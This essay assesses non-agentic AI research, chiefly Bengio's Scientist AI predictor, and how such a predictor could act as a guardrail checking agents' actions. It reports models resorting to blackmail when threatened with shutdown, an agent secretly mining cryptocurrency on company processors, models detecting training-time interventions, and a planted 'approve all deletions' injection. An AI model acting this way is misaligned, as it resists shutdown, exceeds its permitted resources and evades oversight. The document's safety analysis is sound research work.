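# What non-agentic AI research is worth if AI agents are never restricted

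## Non-agentic AI and a future in which agents are never restricted

Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions but has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. An AI agent, by contrast, plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal, with little human direction. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents. A smaller group of researchers works on non-agentic AI, and their best-known project is Scientist AI, a design by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025, is developing it with CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

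One reason to fund non-agentic AI research is that governments may someday restrict agents. In the same interview, Bengio compared the challenge of AI to that of nuclear weapons and called for treaties to manage it. If a treaty barred general-purpose agents, laboratories, hospitals and companies would still want much of the work agents had been doing, and non-agentic systems could take over some of it. But such a treaty may never come. What is the research worth if companies keep building agents, and people keep using them freely, indefinitely?

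### What makes a system an agent

Today's agents behave as they do largely because of how developers train them. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the outcomes of what it does or says. Much as in animal training, small adjustments to the network make behaviour more likely if it scored well and less likely if it scored badly. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers, to teach models to finish tasks with software tools, and to steer them towards behaviour that human raters approve of. Afterwards, the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Researchers call such systems goal-seeking, though Bengio stresses that "seek" is shorthand for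 a mechanism and implies nothing about consciousness.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three properties, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system (a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have none). Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal.

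A chess program is goal-directed, because it scores a win above a loss. But its affordances are limited to chess moves and its knowledge to chess, so nobody worries about losing control of it.

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. In standard training, its score depends only on how much probability it gave to the correct label. It scores best by giving each label the probability the evidence supports, so it has no preference about the answer. Bengio and colleagues point out that giving one category double weight changes this. Suppose that one in three scans of a certain type shows a tumour. The ordinary classifier scores best by reporting a probability of one third. If the developers count every tumour twice, the training data in effect contain two tumours for every two clear scans, and the best report rises to one half. A hospital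 may have excellent reasons to want this, since a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, but the number is then no longer a plain estimate, because it has a preference built into it.

A chatbot can have almost any degree of agency. After pretraining alone, it is a model of what people tend to write and, by this definition, has no goals. Reinforcement learning then adds some. Even without it, a user can put a goal in the prompt, and the model will produce what a person with that goal would probably have written. Affordances also vary widely. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a weighing scale, which can only display a weight, with a language model that has internet access and can send emails, query databases and run code. Connecting a chatbot to those tools makes it much more of an agent, even though its knowledge stays the same.

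The amount of safety gained by removing one property is less settled. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues held that removing any one of the three properties would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. The later LawZero paper by Fornasiere and colleagues makes a weaker claim, that removing one "substantially reduces" the risk. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent, with limited affordances and no goals.

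One can fairly object to calling the result non-agentic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes a question-answering system that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. This seems right about affordances, because people act on answers. When millions of drivers follow the same navigation software, the traffic changes, even if nothing in the software selects routes for their effect on traffic. So the label "non-agentic" has to rest mainly on goal-directedness, that is, on whether anything in the system selects answers for the effects they will have.

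### Oracles, tools and predictors

The idea of non-agentic AI predates current technology. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Giving a superintelligent system safe goals had proved harder than expected, and they hoped an oracle would avoid that problem, but they found that even an oracle would be quite hard to control.

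In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this picture was wrong to start from an agent locked in a box. Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" instead, modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then displays the result in a form that a person can follow, whereas the agent carries out the action. Since nearly all software already worked as a tool, Karnofsky expected that general AI would too.

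That expectation has not held up well. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern gave two reasons to doubt it. The first is economic. People would rather have a task done for them than get advice about it, and keeping a human in the loop limits speed. If a reviewer accounts for half the time that each decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. The second reason is that an agent should also end up better at prediction, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to try next. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool, since it can choose not to act wherever acting does not help.

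The economic half of this argument has held up, since companies did build agents. The proof is weaker than it looks because it assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useless. It also compares only what the two systems can do, not whether anyone can trust the answers of a system trained by reinforcement learning to get results. Flattery is a common example of this problem. Bengio notes that when systems are trained on human approval, text that people want to hear often scores better than text that is true. If non-agentic AI keeps an advantage in a world full of agents, it is probably that training for approval has not distorted its answers.

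Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described general intelligence as a broad set of AI services rather than one mind with a goal. Narrow scientific predictors are another kind of non-agentic AI. For example, developers might train one on chemical structures, each labelled by whether it turned out to be a useful drug, and then have it classify new structures for doctors to test. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, puts such expert tools on the lowest of four levels, "computational oracle", below increasingly autonomous research systems. These tools matter here mostly as competition for general non-agentic systems. They exist without any help from LawZero, so their achievements don't add to the value of new research on general non-agentic systems.

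Scientist AI is the most ambitious member of the family because it is supposed to be general. Its core is a predictor that gives the probability that a statement is true, and its training is designed so that the real-world effects of the predictor's answers never influence the training. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish it from earlier oracle work, which looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed. They want to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. They call such a predictor honest, meaning that it is calibrated and does not answer strategically, though it can still be wrong.

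A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the claims they rate at 70% turn out to be true. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues illustrates failures of calibration with football. A professional pundit may understate their confidence to protect a reputation, while a novice may feel certain that the team with the star player will win. Even a calibrated forecaster may not be useful. If home teams win 45% of matches, a forecaster who answers 45% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular match. A model can also be calibrated about words without being calibrated about the world, since it can predict very accurately what people will write about a subject on which most of them are mistaken. Users need a predictor that is both informed and calibrated about facts. For example, someone who stops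 any action with more than a 2% chance of serious harm needs actions rated at 2% to cause serious harm about 2% of the time.

### What counts as restriction

Restriction here means a law, treaty or enforced agreement that bars or limits building or using general autonomous agents. Examples would include a treaty against training general agents above some level of capability, or a law that allowed them to run only in a few licensed facilities.

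Several things that people loosely call restrictions fall outside the definition:

- A rule that only requires companies to monitor their agents. The agents go on doing the work.
- A company's temporary pause, which the company can end when it likes.
- Voluntary safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working on a standards body, as The Korea Times reported, but a standard for building agents safely leaves people free to build them.
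- A ban on agents in one narrow use, such as driving.

The line is drawn here because non-agentic systems are supposed to do the work of general agents, and they are needed for that only if general agents become unavailable or scarce. A monitoring rule could well help non-agentic AI by creating customers for trustworthy checkers, but agents would still be widespread.

An unrestricted future is one in which no such restriction ever comes into force. Even a ban that arrived decades from now would rule it out. Such a future could still include a good deal of regulation, including audits, liability for damage and duties to report accidents. It is assumed here only to assess what the research would be worth in it, which doesn't imply that it is likely or unlikely.

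Non-agentic AI research might help to bring about a restriction on agents. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues hoped that countries would find it easier to agree on global rules against the worst risks if people had a safe way to get many of AI's benefits. Someone could reasonably fund the research for that reason alone, but it would not have this benefit in a future where agents are never restricted.

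### What is left for non-agentic AI to do

The proposal never depended entirely on a ban on agents. The 2025 paper gives three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists, checking the actions of agents, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. It says explicitly that the second is a precaution in case society builds powerful agents anyway. LawZero's current description of the work mentions guardrails and oversight for agents before it mentions scientific breakthroughs. Bengio has added a fourth use, designing safe agents on the same foundation, and all four remain possible if agents are never restricted.

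- Checking agents' actions. A monitor watches an agent's behaviour and raises alarms. A guardrail checks each proposed action or answer and can block it before it takes effect. If an agent is about to delete a company's old customer records, a guardrail built on a predictor would estimate the probability that the deletion does serious harm, and stop it if the figure exceeded a limit that people had set. A monitor might only alert an engineer, perhaps after the records had gone.
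- Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. A trustworthy predictor could help researchers judge whether a new training method is likely to work.
- Science. The predictor could weigh competing hypotheses and help to choose experiments that would tell them apart.
- Forming part of safer agents. Here the predictor supplies the knowledge and the estimates of risk, while separate software does the acting.

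The first and last of these jobs depend on agents existing, so a strict ban would shrink them and an unrestricted future makes them more important. Without restrictions, this research loses the job of providing a substitute for agents, but some of its other jobs grow.

Whether any of the four is worth funding depends on three questions. The most basic is whether it would work in time. A guardrail that becomes reliable five years after companies have given agents control of their networks comes too late for the years when they most needed it, and one much less capable than the agent it checks may not be able to interpret what the agent is doing.

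Even if the system's design is sound, companies may not use it. Without a legal requirement, a company has to choose the system for its own reasons and will weigh the running costs, the delays and the harmless actions blocked by mistake.

The last question is how much better the system is than the best substitute, meaning whatever would do the same job if nobody had done the non-agentic research. For checking agents, the substitute might be an ordinary language model instructed to look for trouble. The added value of the research is only the improvement over that substitute. Because all three answers have to be favourable, middling ones quickly reduce the total. For example, using invented figures, a use with a 50% chance of being ready in time and a 40% chance of being adopted once ready delivers, on average, a fifth of its added value.

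Restriction makes the most difference to what people would use instead of Scientist AI. If the law forbids general agents, a biologist who wants help with a research problem might compare Scientist AI with a narrow drug classifier and a few capable colleagues. The same biologist would compare it with an agent that can read the literature, propose the hypothesis, write the analysis code and order the materials for the experiment if agents were legal.

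## How a predictor without goals is meant to be built, and whether it would stay that way

All four uses assume that the predictor gives honest probabilities and has no goals of its own. If it had a hidden goal, a company that relied on it to check agents would have another system to check. Bengio and colleagues published the most detailed version of the design in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper is entirely theoretical. It sets requirements for each part of the system, argues that a system meeting them would be accurate and safe, and proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

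### Where unintended goals come from

The design is a response to what Bengio's group calls implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* contrasts this with explicit agency, such as a loop of ordinary code that keeps prompting a model until it finishes a task. Anyone can read the loop and see what it is for, but implicit agency is in the network's weights, where it is hard to find. In one of LawZero's examples, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and was using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which the security department noticed before the research team did.

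LawZero blames both stages of training for giving language models goals. People's writing expresses what they want, including to stay alive, and a model trained to imitate that writing picks up the same patterns. Reinforcement learning then strengthens them. LawZero cites 2024 work by Margaret Li and colleagues, who described a trade-off in which this later training makes a model better at behaving as one coherent agent but worse at predicting the full range of human text.

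The evidence that the behaviour exists is stronger than the evidence about its cause. LawZero acknowledges that the best-known laboratory studies found signs of implicit agency without tracing it to a source, and that their scenarios were partly contrived. In one study, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email and threatened to shut them down, and the models resorted to blackmail. When the researchers told Claude to put ethical principles first, it stopped. This result fits LawZero's view that the training method is at fault, but it also fits the view that developers can fix the problem with better instructions and rewards. If they can, the case for a new kind of system is weaker.

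In the Scientist AI design, contextualisation is meant to stop the predictor from learning goals by imitation, and consequence invariance is meant to stop it from learning them through reward.

### From raw text to a released answer

The first step, contextualisation, turns every source into statements that are definitely true or false, and marks each as a fact or a communication. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proofs. Almost everything else becomes a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but the training data would record only that the society stated this in 2025. Utterances that make no claim, such as "Hello!", can also be included, because it is true or false that a particular person said them.

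The predictor then learns to explain a threat in a novel or an email as an event, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to continue it. This may matter quite a lot, because LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* reports Anthropic's finding that training on text about bad behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way.

No one has published a method for contextualising data at scale. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for it but no algorithm. The software would have to process a large part of everything people have written and decide what counts as a measurement. A table in a medical journal could be a set of measurements, or a claim by some doctors to have made them. The paper's own examples show how hard it is to be consistent. It treats "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, although published scientific theories are supposed to be treated as communications. Mistakes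 could be serious, because the predictor treats anything marked as a fact as certain. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and suggest checks on data quality and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

The predictor is a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y|x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability reached by starting with a set of possible explanations of the world, giving simpler ones more weight, and reweighting them by how well they account for the data. The training loss, a measure of error, reaches zero only if the predictor agrees with the posterior on every question.

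Suppose a company announces that its new battery lasts twenty years. In this invented example, the chance of this was 10% before the announcement. A company with such a battery would announce it 90% of the time, and a company without one would make the same claim 30% of the time. So there is a 9% chance that the claim is both true and announced, and a 27% chance that it is false and announced. The predictor treats the announcement as evidence and raises the probability that the battery lasts twenty years from 10% to 9 in 36, or 25%, rather than simply repeating the claim.

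More computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but the posterior is only as good as the data and the starting assumptions.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, because there are far too many possible explanations. For an easy question, one pass through the network may be good enough. For harder ones, a second model, the explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on the answer. If the question is whether a bridge will close next month, the explainer might propose "the last inspection found cracks". The predictor could put the chance of cracks at 20%, the chance of closure with cracks at 70%, and the chance of closure without them at 5%. The overall chance of closure is then 14% plus 4%, or 18%. The system would average over several such sets of statements, which users could read.

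The explainer can propose anything, but the predictor assigns all the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the arrangement as a generator that a neutral estimator holds accountable.

During training, whenever a source claims x, the explainer must also include "x is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. Otherwise the predictor would train on very few plain factual statements, since most of its data are communications.

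A lot depends on whether the network learns to treat "x is true" as a claim about the world. For decades doctors wrote that stress caused stomach ulcers, but a bacterium turned out to cause many of them. A network could do well on most medical text by taking "x is true" to mean "doctors say x". Bengio and colleagues reply that a fact has to explain many kinds of record at once, including test results and the outcomes of treatment, and that a distorted meaning would fit some of them badly. That seems plausible for ulcers, where there are plenty of measurements, but less convincing for a question such as why a government started a war, where nearly all the evidence is what people wrote. Bengio and colleagues treat their reply as an assumption to be tested, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what people claim.

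The last part is the outer code, which is ordinary software between the predictor and its users. It can withhold an answer, for example when releasing it would raise the predicted chance of harm too much. The outer code is allowed to consider consequences because people wrote its rules and can inspect them. The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers.

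### Keeping consequences out of training

Training is consequence-invariant if the predictor learns only from a fixed set of past records and cannot be rewarded, penalised or selected based on what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero calls the resulting system disinterested.

Reinforcement learning breaks this rule by design, because it rewards a model for the results of its answers, whether honesty or concealment produced them.

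Rewarding accuracy would also be unsafe if developers measured it after releasing the predictions. If a respected system forecast that a bank would fail, customers could withdraw their money and cause the failure, and the forecast would score as correct. Training of this kind would favour self-fulfilling forecasts, even though developers rewarded only accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues also rule out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how they performed after release. This would be awkward for most companies, because a lot of software is developed by trying two versions on live customers and keeping the more successful one. Developers may still include records of what happened after release in later training data, but only as ordinary observations.

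The rule forbids only selection for consequences, so the predictor can still learn to estimate them, such as what would happen if a city closed a road or if the predictor itself published a certain forecast.

The requirement has a mathematical version based on symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, consequence-invariant training should treat a predictor exactly as it treats a counterpart with the labels of those futures swapped, so the training can't favour one future over the other.

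The paper illustrates this with a number that moves one step left or right each turn. The published prediction affects which way it moves. If left and right are otherwise interchangeable, a predictor with the symmetry can push the number right at +3 only if it pushes it left equally hard at −3. It cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because that would mean pushing right at both +3 and −3. It could steer the number towards zero, because it can do that by pushing left at +3 and equally hard right at −3.

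So the protection is real in the example but has gaps. Its strength depends on how many outcomes have mirror images that the predictor can express in its questions, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also say that the property is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the plain-language rule is an open question. An auditor would need to see the training code and the records of how the developers chose the final version.

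### The safety theorem

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so the developers will always get an imperfect predictor. The main safety result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the chance that the one they get is dangerous.

People first specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers, even though the outer code withholds every answer it flags. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For rare events, a fixed rise in log-odds multiplies the probability by a roughly fixed factor. If the limit allowed the odds to double, for example, the probability of a harm could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000 before the predictor counted as dangerous.

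Risk in this definition means risk according to the posterior, which may differ from the true risk. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, a predictor that misses it does not count as dangerous.

Next, group all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. Let C be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. The theorem is that, at every step of training,

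probability of having a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Whichever band training has reached, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the overall chance would be at most one in a million. But if C were also a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1.

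This all depends on C and R being small, and nobody can calculate either for a real system. The argument that R is small is that this kind of harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, it would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000.

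They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is a poor guide to the risk, because the mistakes would probably share a cause. A predictor that consistently underestimates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 of them. If one predictor in a hundred had that flaw, the fraction would be 1%, not 10 to the power of −20,000. A hidden goal would also be a shared cause. The risk therefore depends mainly on how often training produces a single flaw that causes all the harmful mistakes.

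An appendix gives a more careful, geometric argument. A predictor can be asked an enormous number of questions, and only a few of them matter to a particular harm. If its errors were spread at random, a tiny share would fall on those few questions, and the chance of a much larger share would shrink exponentially as the number of questions grew. The argument works only if errors are spread roughly this way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if harmful errors barely affect the training loss. To reduce that risk, they require training to give safety questions substantial weight.

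The case for a small C rests mostly on consequence invariance. Nothing in training rewards harmful effects, so there is no obvious reason it would favour dangerous predictors. But training does favour accurate ones, and if accurate networks also tend to contain mechanisms for pursuing goals, the dangerous fraction could grow anyway. The paper allows for accidental links like this and assumes that they are limited. Researchers could test that assumption by taking predictors with similar loss and checking whether the quantities that steer training, such as gradients, also identify the dangerous ones.

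The safety case also requires the starting assumptions and data to be neutral, meaning that nobody chose them to produce a harmful posterior. And a perfect predictor behind the outer code must be safe over a whole period of use. Checking each answer separately wouldn't establish this, since thousands of acceptable increases in risk could add up to an unacceptable one.

A simpler result does not require C to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the outer code around it, the predictor is too. This holds only in the limit, so a developer can infer little from it about a system trained on a finite budget.

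Several problems are outside the argument altogether:

- Honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.
- Misuse, where the predictor answers honestly and someone uses the answer to do harm.
- Inputs that an attacker has written to mislead the system.
- Agents that people build on top of the predictor.
- Several predictors interacting with one another.

A predictor's unintentional errors matter most when it is used to check agents. If it wrongly approves one command and an agent wipes a hospital's records, the approval may be an isolated error with no hidden goal behind it. The theorem doesn't protect against such errors, so a predictor without goals can still be bad at blocking harmful actions.

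Researchers could try to disprove the theorem's assumptions by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would show that R is not small. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed them.

### How much a hidden goal costs

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI also argued that hidden goals are unlikely because they make a theory more complex. In the Bayesian approach, a theory's starting probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, and a theory that includes a hidden agenda needs extra bits to specify the agenda. Ten extra bits would divide the starting probability by 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would presumably need many more. The agenda would also tend to make the theory worse at predicting the data, and would use computing power that the network needs for other things.

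A factor of 1,024 is small in this setting. The longer theory would make up the difference if it gave each of just 1,000 independent records a probability 0.7% higher than its rival did, and the training data would contain vastly more than 1,000 records. The argument therefore works only if the agenda doesn't improve prediction at all or takes a very long description. Any good theory of the world has to describe people and companies that pursue goals, so it already contains most of what it needs to describe another agent, and adding one might make it only slightly longer.

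A more basic problem is that the penalty lowers the starting probability of theories about the world, which are what the posterior weighs. A goal that formed in the network's weights during training would not be a theory about the world, so the penalty would not apply to it. The 2026 paper handles this case separately, as a departure from the posterior that the theorem has to cover. The 1,024 figure is therefore some reason to think that an ideal reasoner would not believe in hidden agendas without evidence, but very little reason to think that a trained network won't have a hidden agenda of its own.

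### Would its predictions be any good?

The 2025 proposal included asking the predictor questions as if its answer would have no effect, for example as if someone would delete it immediately. Critics objected that a predictor would do worse if it had to ignore its own influence. People use the forecasts they ask for, so the predictor would be describing a slightly different world from the one its users live in. This hardly matters for an eclipse, but it could make a forecast about a bank in trouble useless.

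The 2026 version largely meets this objection. The predictor can estimate what will happen if the outer code publishes a particular forecast, and the outer code then searches for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. But the predictor needs to have learned how people respond to its forecasts, and there may be little past data on that. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases and adding the results to the training data.

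A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one correct answer. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is 2%, but a 95% chance if the published forecast is 95%, because customers would panic. Either forecast would be accurate. The outer code has to choose between them, using rules that people have written and audited, and would presumably publish the 2%. This is a choice about what should happen to the bank, so the complete system does have a preference. The advantage is that anyone with access to the code can see what it is.

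Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once published, because people react to it. For example, drivers might avoid a road if the forecast chance of a jam is above 50% and take it otherwise. The true chance might then be 20% after a high forecast and 80% after a low one. In such cases, the outer code can release the forecast that comes closest to being right, or release none.

Another complaint is that a system which never acts cannot learn what causes what. Umbrellas and wet streets go together, but nobody could tell from this alone whether umbrellas make streets wet. The objection is weaker than it seems, because the training data can include the results of experiments that other people have run, and because causes come before their effects, so the order of events is also evidence. Bengio and colleagues also allow the outer code to search databases and run tools, as long as the results enter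 the system only as information. But as Gwern points out, an agent can choose its next experiment, so the predictor's safety may come with some loss of ability.

On accuracy in general, the paper shows that confident mistakes, such as giving a statement more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, become vanishingly rare with enough training. This follows almost immediately from an assumption that the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people actually ask, so the result adds little to that assumption. It also covers only typical questions. The predictor could remain overconfident on unusual ones, and an agent trying to get a bad action approved would have every reason to look for them.

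### Would it have goals anyway?

A network might develop goals even if nothing in its training rewards them. It would then contain what researchers call an inner optimiser, a process that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own. A good predictor has to model people who plan and deceive, so it will contain some of the skills such a process would need. Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling an agent is different from being one, and that an inner optimiser could cause the harms they consider only by producing a consistent pattern of false answers. They argue that such patterns should be rare and that nothing in training favours them. This is the same argument as the theorem's, and it has the same weakness, because one internal process could produce the whole pattern.

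The explainer is supposed to help by putting the system's reasoning into statements that people can read and that the predictor must score consistently. A false explanation would have to be consistent with everything else the predictor reports. But a network may represent things that don't appear in its statements. Getting a model to report what it represents is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the paper claims only a partial solution.

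It still seems reasonable to expect fewer accidental goals from this kind of training. A system that developers rewarded over several years for raising a company's share price would almost have to become an effective agent. Developers reward today's language models for much shorter tasks, and they would not reward Scientist AI for the effects of its answers at all. The further training is from rewarding long-term results, the less it selects for the ability to bring them about.

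However, if a predictor needs more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, and if larger training runs are more likely to produce goals by accident, part of the safety gain would disappear. No one has measured the net effect.

Some critics think the design relies too heavily on a sharp distinction between agents and non-agents. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest, even though the program itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a predictor that identifies which plan would probably cure a disease has produced something close to a plan of action, and people will be tempted to follow it.

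One way to tell a predictor from an agent is to check whether the answers depend on who is listening. An agent that wants a patient to take a drug will say whatever gets the patient to take it, so it will tell a trusting patient and a suspicious one different things. An honest predictor gives both the same probability that the drug will work, except when the forecast is self-fulfilling, in which case the outer code makes the choice. By this test, the chess classifier alone is not trying to win, but the classifier combined with the person or program that plays its moves is. The distinction is useful, but it applies only to the predictor itself, which anyone could still wrap in code that turns it into an agent.

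### Experiments so far

There is very little experimental evidence on the design. The July 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves tests of contextualisation, caution and the meaning of factual statements to future work. Earlier researchers trained neural networks to sample causal explanations roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, but only in narrow fields with short theories.

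LawZero lists a 2026 experimental paper in which Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues altered the internal activity of existing language models. While a model read one sentence, they either switched off some of its activity or added random noise, then asked it which sentence they had altered. Models from three families could tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used the switching-off method, called dropout, during training, so a model that can detect it might be able to tell when it is being trained, which would be worrying if the model had something to hide. But the experiment used ordinary language models, so it doesn't test whether a Scientist AI predictor would be honest.

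Larger tests still seem to be ahead. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA and described them as essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. The full design calls for training a predictor from scratch on contextualised data. Bengio and colleagues suggest a smaller experiment that could come sooner. It would train an existing language model further on contextualised data with the new objective and test whether the model becomes safer and reasons more accurately. A good result would be encouraging, but the model would already have learned to imitate people before the experiment began.

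## How a non-agentic predictor would check an agent's actions

A predictor used as a guardrail estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the outer code decides what to do about the action. To be useful, the predictor has to give harmful actions a high enough probability that the code stops them, and harmless ones a low enough probability that people can get on with their work.

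Stopping an action in time is an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape a testing environment. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A guardrail built on a predictor would work much the same way, but would have to estimate the risk of whatever harm people specified.

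### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose an agent is clearing space on a company's servers and proposes to delete a folder of old customer records. The company has told its agents not to destroy records that customers need. With invented figures, the check would go roughly like this:

1. The agent submits the command without running it. The outer code adds the context, including the task, the contents of the folder and what the agent has done so far.
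2. The predictor weighs the plausible readings of the rule. "Need" probably means that customers use the records now (75%), but it could include records they might want in a future tax dispute (25%).
3. It estimates the chance that the deletion breaks the rule under each reading. This is almost zero under the first and 8% under the second, so the overall chance is 2%.
4. It makes the same estimate for leaving the folder alone. The answer is 0.1%, because a disk might fail and destroy the records anyway.
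5. The outer code compares the two estimates, then releases the command, blocks it or passes it to a human.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes the comparison in log-odds:

excess = logit(probability of harm if the agent acts) − logit(probability of harm if it abstains),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The outer code blocks the action if the excess reaches a threshold. Here the two log-odds are −3.9 and −6.9, so the excess is about 3.0 and a threshold of 2 blocks the deletion. That threshold lets an action multiply the odds of harm by up to 7.4, so the agent could have raised the risk from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

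The paper states this rule for deciding whether to release one of the predictor's own answers, where withholding the answer is usually safe. To apply the rule to an agent's actions, people also have to choose a safe default, because doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, an agent that adjusts a patient's ventilator could do more harm by stopping than by making a slightly risky change. The formula has only two outcomes, but a company could send borderline cases, such as those with an excess between 1 and 2, to a human.

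Because the rule is relative, it can block an action with a tiny risk and allow one with a large risk. An action that raises the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in a hundred million has an excess of 2.3, so a threshold of 2 blocks it. An action that raises the chance from 30% to 60% has an excess of only 1.3, so it is allowed. Bengio and colleagues set a floor under the probabilities, mainly to avoid infinite log-odds, and a high enough floor would also stop the rule from blocking actions with tiny risks. To block actions with large risks, a company would probably also want an absolute limit on the probability of harm.

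Contextualisation seems particularly useful for checking agents. If the agent attached a note to its command saying the records were duplicates, the predictor would treat the note only as the agent's claim. A planted line in the folder, such as "approve all deletions", would likewise be evidence only that someone had written it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against such attacks, but they haven't tested it.

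### Averaging over theories, or trusting the most cautious one

Suppose two theories explain the evidence about the folder equally well. One is that the folder is a duplicate, so deleting it does no harm. The other is that it is the only copy, so deleting it has a 40% chance of causing serious harm. A system that settles on one theory may pick the harmless one and report no risk. Averaging the two theories gives a 20% chance of serious harm, which is enough to stop the deletion under any sensible limit.

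Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can hide a danger that only a few theories predict. If nineteen of twenty equally plausible theories predict no harm and the other predicts a 40% chance of it, the average is 2%, but the one may be right. The guardrail idea grew out of this problem. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which, but the highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's. However, a large committee will nearly always include someone who predicts disaster, so the method also has to consider how plausible each theory is.

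The paper proves bounds for two situations. In the easier one, the data are independent observations from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. With enough data, this estimate is never below the true risk. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. An agent's observations are also not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

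The other bound holds even if the data aren't independent, because data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. For example, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below 5% of its starting value is at most 5%. So the guardrail can discard very improbable theories and use the highest harm estimate among the rest.

The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that makes up at least a fraction α of the running total, counting the theory itself. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 5%. The guardrail keeps the third theory, which makes up 9 of the first 99 percentage points, and drops the fourth, which makes up 1 of 100. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk.

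This guarantee can require a very small α. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in 1,000, being 95% sure would require an α below one in 20,000. A realistic theory of the world would have a far lower prior. If each bit needed to describe a theory halved its probability, a 100-bit theory would start at about one in 10^30. With α that small, the guardrail would have to keep an enormous number of far-fetched theories, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action. The guarantee also wouldn't apply if the true theory was never on the list.

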